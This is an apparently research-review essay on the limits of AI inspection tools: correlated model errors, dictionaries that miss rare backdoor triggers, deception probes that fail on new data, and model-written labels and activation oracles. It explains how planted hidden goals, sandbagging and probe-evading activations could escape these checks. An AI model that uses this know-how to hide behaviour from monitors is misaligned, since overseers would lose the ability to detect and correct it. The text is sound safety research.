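| All | 0.0049 | 0.005 |
| Half | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.0001 |
| None | −0.0001 | 0 |

If two methods have no hard cases in common, they never fail together. But if one avoids half of the other's hard cases, the rate of joint failure only halves, and is still 25 times what it would be if they failed independently. To do as well as independent methods, they must share no more hard cases than two sets chosen at random would.

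Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the 1986 experiment and a negative one in data from an experiment where researchers had planted errors in programs. They call the negative case contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They conclude more modestly that, if two methods are equally good, using one version from each should usually be safer than using two versions from the same method.

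This advice does not hold when one method is so much less reliable than the other that its different weaknesses do not make up for its extra failures. It also assumes that one correct version is enough, as in a reactor protection system that either of two programs can trigger. With a two-out-of-three vote, different methods can do worse than a single method. Airbus used different methods for the A320's flight-control software, but Boeing decided against software diversity on its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements.

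These formulas describe averages over programs that people might have written, but an engineer has to judge specific programs. In practice, nobody can measure θ for a new project, because that would take many independently written versions. The engineer can test the finished system, but to be 99% confident that it fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, they would need about 46,000 demands without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

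### Why this does not defeat diverse double-compiling

In his dissertation, Wheeler considers whether Knight and Leveson's result undermines DDC, which also relies on two separately written programs. He argues that the circumstances are very different.

In the 1986 experiment, all the programmers were trying to meet the same specification, and the danger was that two of them would make the same mistake, such as forgetting that an angle can be 180 degrees. DDC is meant to detect a compiler that someone has built to a different specification, one that includes inserting a backdoor and preserving it. That requires clever additional code, and two programmers are extremely unlikely to write the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident.

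Wheeler also points out that Knight and Leveson tested their programs on a million inputs, while DDC has only one relevant input, the pair of source codes for the parent compiler and the compiler under test. It does not matter how often the two compilers would fail together on other programs.

Wheeler concedes that DDC would miss an error if the original compiler and the trusted compiler both mistranslated the source code and happened to produce the same result. Knight and Leveson's findings suggest that this is somewhat more likely than it would be if the compilers failed independently. Wheeler still expects it to be rare, because mature compilers have passed large sets of tests, which usually include compiling themselves. He adds that although DDC is not meant to catch honest errors, it may expose one anyway, as it did with the mistranslated line in the Tiny C Compiler.

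DDC has another advantage over voting. Knight and Leveson counted a shared failure whenever two versions were wrong on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed. In DDC, two different errors would normally produce different files, which would alert the examiner.

Wheeler's argument is strong against accidental corruption but weaker if someone has deliberately sabotaged both compilers. It then depends on the trusted compiler being trustworthy, which the examiner still has to establish.

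### When somebody chooses the case

The formulas for joint failure weight each case by how often it comes up in ordinary use. An attacker can instead submit a hard case every time. In the example where 2% of cases are hard, this raises the probability that two randomly chosen versions both fail from 0.005 to 0.25. If the attacker can also test the particular versions in use and find a case that defeats both, the probability rises to 1.

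In Knight and Leveson's data, a pair of programs failed together on an average of about 13 inputs in a million. But two inputs each caused eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a randomly chosen pair had about an 8% chance of failing together on either one. That is roughly 6,000 times the average rate, and an attacker needs to find only one such input.

A low average rate of joint failure therefore offers little protection against an attacker who looks for cases where the checkers fail together. DDC's single relevant input has the same drawback. The examiner can ignore all other inputs, but an attacker can often predict this one because the source code of many compilers is public.

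When there is an attacker, a better measure is how much effort it would take to subvert every checker that might expose the attack. Wheeler's argument for repeating DDC with different compilers is that it increases this effort.

Each added checker makes an attack harder only if it requires a separate break-in. Suppose an examiner uses five compilers that all came from the same build machine. An attacker who controls that machine can corrupt all five with little more work than corrupting one. Two compilers from unconnected organisations would be a better defence, even if they had more bugs in common. Correlations between checkers' accidental errors can help identify shared components or habits that an attacker might exploit, but they cannot be used to measure how much work the attack would take.

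### Language models that make the same mistakes

N-version programming stayed mostly within safety-critical industries because writing every program several times was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made code much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program written to one specification. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, asking one model for ten versions means drawing ten times from the same population. Using models from several companies is closer to Littlewood and Miller's case of different methods, provided that different things are difficult for different models.

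The evidence so far suggests that checkers meant to be independent often fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

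Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong on a question, two good models may both answer correctly and be marked wrong. This could make accurate models look more alike than they are, though it would not explain why models from the same developer share more errors.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what would be expected by chance. They also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Models used to judge other models' answers gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Such a judge is least useful on errors it would have made itself, which is where an independent check matters most.

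Goel and colleagues also give a reason to look for models that differ. When they trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, much of the improvement depended on differences in what the two models had learned.

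## Dictionaries and probes fitted to the model they inspect

Researchers usually fit the tools they use to inspect a model to that model's own activations. They can't make a probe or a dictionary without running the model, often on millions of words of text. DDC avoids this kind of dependence by keeping the suspect compiler out of the rebuild. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes even though none was built from another, and an inspection tool is usually more closely connected to its model than those models are to each other.

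A model still has less control over a probe or dictionary fitted to it than Thompson's compiler had over its successors. His compiler wrote the next compiler's executable and could put anything in it, whereas a model can influence the tool only through the activations that ordinary software records and uses to fit it.

### What goes into each tool

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a set of activations for each token at every layer.

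| | Probe | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| The model supplies | Activations for each labelled example | Activations for each token in a large body of text |
| The researcher supplies | The examples, their labels, and the layer and tokens to read | The text, the layer, the number of latents and the sparsity setting |
| The result | One direction, which gives one score | Thousands or millions of directions, without labels |

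*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a linear probe as one of the simplest readers of a network's internal state. If x is the list of activations from the chosen layer, the probe calculates:

```
score = w · x + b
P(label is 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
```

The first line multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, sums the results and adds a constant, b, to give a score. The second turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log P(correct label), usually with a small penalty on large weights. The researcher specifies the property only through the labels. If every deceptive example in the training set is also unusually polite, the labels don't show which of the two differences she cares about.

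A dictionary is learned without labels. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines the dictionary as in the first two lines below. The third line is its objective with an L1 penalty, a common choice described in *Position* (2025), a paper on using dictionaries to discover unknown concepts.

```
z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)             how active each latent is
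x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec                   activations rebuilt from the latents
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z1 + z2 + ... + zn)
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which is the total activity of all the latents multiplied by a number, λ, that the researcher chooses. A larger λ reduces this activity but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Some newer dictionaries have no sparsity penalty and instead keep the k most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero.

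This objective does not refer to concepts or to how the model uses its activations. Researchers hope that concepts will emerge because they describe the activations economically. The training text limits how well this can work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if the text mentions a certain chemical only in safety warnings, one latent may represent both the chemical and the warning.

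### Why a dictionary favours common features

Training minimises the average loss over all the tokens in the text, so a feature that appears more often has more influence on the result. A simplified calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of the size of this effect.

Suppose that the activations are a sum of features, each with its own direction of length 1, and that these directions do not interfere with one another. One feature appears on a fraction p of all tokens, always with strength m. If the dictionary has no latent for this feature, each appearance adds m² to the squared error. If it has one, and the latent's activity is z, each appearance costs (m − z)² + λz. The cheapest choice is z = m − λ/2, as long as m is greater than λ/2. The saving is then:

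```
cost without a latent     m²
cost with a latent        (λ/2)² + λ(m − λ/2) = λm − λ²/4
saving per appearance     m² − λm + λ²/4 = (m − λ/2)²
average saving per token  p(m − λ/2)²
```

With λ = 2, an ordinary feature and the trigger for some hidden behaviour might compare like this:

| | Frequency p | Strength m | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feature | 1 token in 10,000 | 5 | 10⁻⁴ × 4² = 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
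| Trigger feature | 1 token in a billion | 20 | 10⁻⁹ × 19² = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The trigger feature is four times as strong as the ordinary one, but a latent for the ordinary feature reduces the training loss about 4,400 times as much. The trigger feature would need a strength of nearly 1,300 for its latent to reduce the loss equally. Since a dictionary has a limited number of latents, training will tend to use them for features like the ordinary one.

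The trigger also has to appear in the training text. A feature with a frequency of one in a billion appears 0.1 times on average in 100 million tokens, so most training sets of that size would not contain it. Removing the sparsity penalty (λ = 0) does not solve the problem, because the saving becomes pm², which is still proportional to the feature's frequency.

The calculation applies to a narrow trigger with its own direction, and triggers in a real model may not fit that description. Directions in real activations interfere, so latents for common features may capture part of a rare one. A trigger could also be an unusual combination of ordinary features. The dictionary might then show each feature correctly, but an examiner would see only familiar concepts and might not notice that the combination mattered. If a model relies on a hidden goal in much of its work, the goal is not a rare feature,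 so this argument gives no reason to expect a dictionary to miss it.

Measurements on real dictionaries agree with the general tendency. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, report that Templeton and colleagues studied groups of features such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that how often a feature occurred predicted whether a dictionary would learn it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that in image models, how well latents matched concepts that people had marked in the images appeared to depend partly on how frequent the concepts were.

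*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes poor coverage of rare concepts as a limitation of standard dictionaries and proposes specialised ones for the rare concepts of a particular field. Such dictionaries could help an examiner who suspects a hidden behaviour involving, say, biology. They are less useful against an attacker who chose a trigger because nobody would think to look for it.

### The part of the activations that a dictionary leaves out

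A dictionary rarely rebuilds activations perfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark call the unexplained remainder "dark matter". Gao and colleagues had earlier found that this error shrinks as dictionaries get larger but seems to level off above zero, so larger dictionaries may never remove it.

Engels and colleagues examined the remainder left by published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 247,000 sets of activations to test whether a simple linear formula could predict the remainder from the original activations. The formula predicted about half of the remainder, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. It did better at predicting the remainder's size, accounting for 70% to 95% of the variation. Because random noise would not be so predictable, they infer that the activations contain large groups of directions that the dictionaries mostly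 fail to learn.

Larger dictionaries also performed worst on the same passages as smaller ones. These passages were difficult for both in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, so a large dictionary is a poor check on what a small one has missed.

The remainder also affects the model's output. When Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activations with incomplete reconstructions, its predictions became worse. The predictable and unpredictable parts of the remainder each contributed to this effect roughly in proportion to their size. A list of active latents, even with a correct label for each, is therefore an incomplete account of what the model is computing, though this is not evidence that the remainder contains anything sinister.

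### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

A dictionary can also seem to explain more than the model has learned. The finding about randomised networks that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

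They trained dictionaries on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size they used the ordinary trained model, the model before any training, and two versions in which they replaced trained weights with random numbers of similar magnitude. One of these two had all its weights replaced, and the other kept the trained tables that link words to activations. As a control, they ran the trained model but fed it fresh random noise in place of each word, so that a repeated word gave a different input each time.

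Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each dictionary. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent from passages that activated it. The model then received passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether those were the tokens that activated the latent. The researchers measured its success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the tool ranks the cases in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

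In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The two versions were also often similar on other common measures, such as how accurately the dictionary rebuilt the activations. The gap was wider in small models, where randomised versions scored lower. That fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random single-layer models.

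A randomised model can produce understandable latents because it still receives real text. Most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, so text already has the sparse structure that a dictionary is designed to extract. Heap and colleagues used small artificial networks to show that random weights can preserve this structure and perhaps strengthen it. They leave open whether preserving or strengthening it explains the results for Pythia.

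The latents did differ in a way that the scores did not reflect. In randomised models, each latent tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries for trained models find nothing real. They recommend routinely including a randomised model for comparison. The experiment covered only one family of models, and one language model wrote and tested all the descriptions.

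*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports that untrained dictionaries got higher concept-matching scores as they got larger, because more latents give more chances of matching a concept by chance. The study therefore subtracts the untrained dictionary's score from the trained dictionary's score.

Researchers can also test dictionaries on tasks with known answers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if latents stand for concepts, a probe that reads a few relevant latents should outperform one that reads raw activations. They expected the largest advantage when training examples are few, unevenly divided between classes or partly mislabelled. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and tested whether adding dictionary-based probes would help a researcher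 who already had five ordinary probing methods.

The dictionary-based probe gave no gain on average. With plentiful data, it looked like the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it to the options slightly lowered overall performance. Harder conditions did not help it either, and on eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, it often did worse than an ordinary probe.

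One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", first in English and then in another language. The eight latents that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved AUROC by 0.024 on the new inputs. Using a single latent made the result worse on another task, recognising politicians. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that dictionaries may still be useful for other purposes.

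### Control tasks for probes

Probes raise a related doubt, because a probe may predict its labels accurately either because the model represents the property or because the probe learned the task from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, such as always tagging "dog" as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag.

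They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the small neural network scored about equally well on the real task. The neural network did almost as well on meaningless tags, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Even the linear probe could memorise a good deal.

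*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises using the control task as one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. The control task is therefore best solved by a lookup table, which makes it an odd comparison for a task that depends on context.

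Researchers have since adapted the idea to other tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activations taken from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes must therefore have used information other than position.

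A probe may also only recognise telltale words in the input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* recommends comparing any new probe for harmful requests with a classifier that sees only the text, using prompts whose wording does not reveal the answer. If the text classifier does equally well, looking inside the model was unnecessary.

### Deception probes outside their training data

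These checks still do not show whether a probe will work on cases unlike those in its training set. This matters most for deception, since an examiner cannot collect examples of a lie that nobody has discovered. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published several deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Moustafa, Feser and Mai note in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) that one of these probes separated deceptive from honest responses almost perfectly in the original tests. That probe read the model's activations after someone had asked the model whether its last response was deceptive.

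Later tests have been much less favourable. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt eight earlier probes, including three by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, one by Cundy and Gleave, and one from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). They tested the probes on 8,916 answers from three language models. Half of the answers were honest. In the other half, the model played a character who denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

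Most probes separated these answers well, but they could have done so by detecting the instruction to play a character, which preceded every false answer. When the researchers placed true and false answers after the same instruction, several probes scored below chance.

In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. For example, when the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

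| What the probe's training examples contrast | Original instructions | Same instruction for true and false answers | Wrong answer obeys the formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters who deceive or tell the truth (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney, Africa and Irving) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
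| True and false replies to the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, including falsehoods the model was told to state (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the role-play test, von Klinski and colleagues count a model as lying if it contradicts what it would say as an ordinary assistant, because users see the same falsehood either way. One could object that a model playing a flat-earther is not really lying, but the earlier probes did even worse on the formatting test, which does not depend on that definition. The probes seem to have learned to recognise whether the model was following instructions, which normally goes together with honesty in their training data.

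This is also a common-cause failure. On the formatting test, every earlier probe except one scored below chance, and the exception tended to rank answers backwards in general. An examiner who used several of these probes would often have seen them agree on the wrong answer.

The probe in the last row did better because von Klinski and colleagues trained it on examples where honesty and obedience conflict. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, since they chose its training data with that problem in mind. They expect other misleading patterns that they have not found.

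In Moustafa, Feser and Mai's study, the probes did not transfer on average. They were trained on data that included 1,000 examples from Cundy and Gleave's collection, then tested on four unfamiliar kinds of lie told by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. A standard linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained separately on each kind of lie averaged 0.93, but the comparison is inexact because these probes read activations at a different point, after a follow-up question.

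The average combines scores that varied widely by type of deception. When the model tried to convince someone of something false about itself, such as that it was human, the linear probe scored 0.84 at the better of two layers. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the probe scored about 0.14 at both layers. Reversing the probe's verdicts would have made it work in the second case but fail in the first. Moustafa and colleagues also tried dictionary latents instead of raw activations on a Gemma model and found no consistent improvement.

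Problems with the tests may explain some of these failures. Two of the four tests come from the set of lies told under harmful prompts, and *Did you lie?* reports errors in that set's labels. It also questions whether models trained to have secrets hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If they do not, a probe that finds no lie may be right.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examines whether probes do poorly on new datasets because the activations lack the necessary information or because the probe fails to use it. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it could, the probe's AUROC was 0.606. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869, so the activations contained information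 that the first probe did not use.

They then restricted the original probe to a few directions, chosen by checking the results on the new task. Its AUROC rose to 0.832, although its weights still came only from the role-play examples. The first probe had evidently relied on directions that distinguished lies from truth in the role-play scenarios but not elsewhere. An examiner without sandbagging examples could not have chosen the directions this way. When a language model chose them by reading descriptions of each direction, the AUROC rose only to 0.662.

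Other studies also find that the training examples matter a great deal:

- Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 collapsed when the same kind of material appeared in a different writing style. After training on varied styles, they averaged between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they had not seen.
- *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Choosing one probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by only 0.032. Matching a probe to each kind could raise it by 0.108, but the researchers worked that out after seeing the results.
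- *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with very long inputs and with conversations of several turns.

The best results so far come from much broader training data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. In nearly all of them, something earlier in the conversation shows whether the final statement is false. The hardest tests had no such clue and used planted-objective models, which researchers train to have a hidden goal or secret to test inspection tools.

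Two of these models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one was lying, so nobody could have told them apart by reading the transcript. The best probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold fixed beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney, Africa and Irving had found probes ineffective in this setting.

The successful probe was a small neural network, not a simple linear probe, and it combined activations from many tokens and six layers. Hewitt and Liang's experiment is a reason to distrust flexible probes, but memorising the training set would not have helped this one with hidden goals it had never seen. A more serious reservation is that most of the training conversations were artificial, and for most of the models tested, other models had written them. Hollinsworth and colleagues have shown that deception probes can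 work far outside their training data, but it is still unknown how well they would work on a goal that a model acquired without anyone planting it.

### A limited tool and a steered one

Describing a failed probe or an incomplete dictionary as a model hiding something conflates two claims. One is that the model limits what the tool can learn, because the tool has only the activations that the model produces on the chosen inputs. The other is that the model deliberately produces activations that will mislead the tool.

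Strong evidence supports the first claim, and none of it depends on the second being true. Heap and colleagues' randomised models had learned nothing and could not have intended anything, yet dictionaries fitted to them scored well. Kumar repaired his probes by adding more varied examples, without changing the model. The tendency to miss rare features comes from averaging the loss over ordinary text, so it would affect an honest model just as much.

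To support the second claim, a researcher would have to show that the model's activations change in response to signs of inspection, much as Thompson's code recognises the compiler's source. She could record the activations on the same text with and without such signs, and check that the tool fails only when the signs are present. She could then reverse the change inside the model and see whether the tool works again. Even a positive result would not show where the behaviour came from. An attacker might have trained the model to defeat the tool, in which case the purpose would be the attacker's. Developers could also cause the behaviour by accident if they trained the model to avoid setting off a probe, because that training can reward the model for activations that evade the probe as well as for honest answers.

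More varied text and examples should improve a tool that is merely limited, as they did for Kumar and for Hollinsworth and colleagues. But if a model or an attacker is working against the tool, new examples will help only if the deception does not extend to them.

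## When a model writes, labels or becomes the inspection tool

A probe or a dictionary depends on the inspected model only for its activations. Language models often play a larger part in inspection, such as writing the descriptions that people read, answering questions about another model's activations, or writing the software that runs a test. If the model doing this work is the inspected model or is closely related to it, the arrangement looks more like Thompson's attack, in which the suspect compiler compiled its own replacement.

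### Labels that models write and score

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 labelled every neuron in GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* summarises the three steps. GPT-4 reads passages of text and the neuron's activity on them, then writes an explanation. Next, it simulates the neuron by predicting its activity from the explanation. Finally, a program compares the predictions with the real activity.

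*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies the same loop to dictionary latents. The researchers measured each latent's activation on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments that activated the latent most. GPT-4 then wrote the label, and GPT-3.5 ran the simulation.

The score is the correlation between the real activity, a, and the predicted activity, p, over all the tokens:

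```
r = Σ(a − mean a)(p − mean p) / √( Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(p − mean p)² )
```

Suppose that a latent has the label "storms" and the test passage contains these five tokens:

| | ships | met | storms | and | waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Activity predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 60/√(48 × 80), or about 0.97. The label "danger" would probably get the same score, because the passage mentions no other danger.

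OpenAI scored GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 reached 0.8. They were also worse than explanations written by people.

GPT-4 was much more capable than the model it was labelling. OpenAI eventually wants to interpret its largest models, and there may be no stronger model to label them. The developer would then have to use the same model, a weaker one or another company's, which may make many of the same mistakes. Even when a separate model writes the labels, it may also be used to test them, although the test should be an independent check. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Google's Gemini Flash wrote the explanations and then simulated the latents on the same passages it had used to write them. A high score on such a test cannot show that a label works on new text or that a different reader would understand it the same way.

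The scores also depend heavily on choices unrelated to the dictionary. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text, the random selection of examples, the model writing the labels and the wording of the labels. For simulation scores on a small Pythia model, the random selection alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of dictionary for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring latents in one random selection had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. Rewording the labels made little difference to simulation scores, which suggests that the simulator was responding to their meaning.

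In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a scorer may not need the label. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs of fuzzing, the test that Heap and colleagues used to see whether labels fit marked tokens, for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. The software had cropped each activating passage around the most active token, so that token was nearly always in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models, which read the labels, got 0.838.

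Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. A second rule, which only counts the marks and does not depend on the least certain part of the reconstruction, reached 0.969.

Despite Chen's results, the labels do contain information about the latents. On passages cropped at random, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 in simulation with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely made the same mistake, so they were probably not using this shortcut. Even so, a high score on the stored tests is weak evidence of how much information the labels contain.

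These faults are accidental, but *DECODE* (2026) cites findings that language models can also produce deliberately deceptive labels. The DECODE system looks for unreliable labels by comparing several independent model-written explanations of each latent.

### A copy of the model as its interpreter

An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by fine-tuning (further training) a copy of the model whose activations it would read.

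The examiner runs the inspected model on a prompt and saves some of its activations. The oracle then receives a question, such as whether a film review is positive, preceded by placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, software adds a saved activation, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, in an early layer:

```
new h = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖
```

Dividing v by ‖v‖ keeps its direction but sets its length to 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ then makes it as long as h. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the saved activation but not its original length.

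Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after the saved activations.

They then tested the oracles on models with planted objectives. One set of models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On another task, involving secret instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only questioned the model.

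Karvonen and colleagues had trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, which did not yet contain the secrets, so the oracles' own weights could not have contained them either. An oracle, like an old version of a suspect compiler in DDC, can help expose something added after it diverged from the model it inspects, but not necessarily anything that both inherited.

Oracles also have problems that do not involve shared secrets. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case it reveals only what a reader could have worked out from the text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what activations represent from what an oracle can put into words, so a concept may be present even if the oracle does not mention it.

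An oracle's answers also come with no measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested several ways of estimating that confidence on models with a secret word. For free-text answers, the best estimate came from asking the oracle the same question 20 times and measuring how often its answers agreed. When the examiner could list the possible words, having the oracle score each one worked better. Repeated answers can reveal an oracle's uncertainty, but they are unlikely to expose a mistake it makes every time.

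### Descriptions that only have to be recognisable

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, learns to describe activations without a list of correct answers. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, it consists of two language models. A verbaliser turns an activation, h, into a written description, z, and a reconstructor tries to turn the description back into the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

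```
loss = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²
```

This objective doesn't require the description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. For example, if the verbaliser always described activations about tax law, and no others, as "a letter from an angry uncle", the reconstructor could learn to recover those activations perfectly.

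*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of this gap from Chalnev, who built a similar tool. The tool's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. The study also reports descriptions that reflected the verbaliser's own processing instead of the inspected model's.

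A description's claims about the general theme of a text are more reliable than its specific claims, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are also more reliable. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make checking easier by splitting the work between two models. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate, unchanged model answers questions about the reconstruction. A person can read the reconstruction and see whether it supports the answer. This method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the strongest alternative they tested.

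### The most accurate explainer is a close relative

An examiner might prefer an interpreter unrelated to the inspected model, but this has a cost. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to explain the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For dictionary latents, a language model judged how closely each explanation matched a reference label. For raw activations, the researchers used simulation scores. Both scales run up to 100:

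| Model trained to explain Llama 3.1 8B | Dictionary latents | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, larger, with no prepared translation | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a prepared translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The "translation" is a set of weights that converts the smaller model's activations into a form the larger model can use. Without any preparation, the larger model did worst. Preparing the translation beforehand brought the larger model within about two points of the smaller one on latents, but it remained far behind on raw activations.

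Li and colleagues use the term "privileged access" for the advantage a model has in explaining itself. However, Llama 3 explained Llama 3.1 about as well as Llama 3.1 did. The advantage comes from having similar activations, which a closely related model also has. The most accurate explainer is therefore likely to share the inspected model's history, and perhaps its hidden faults.

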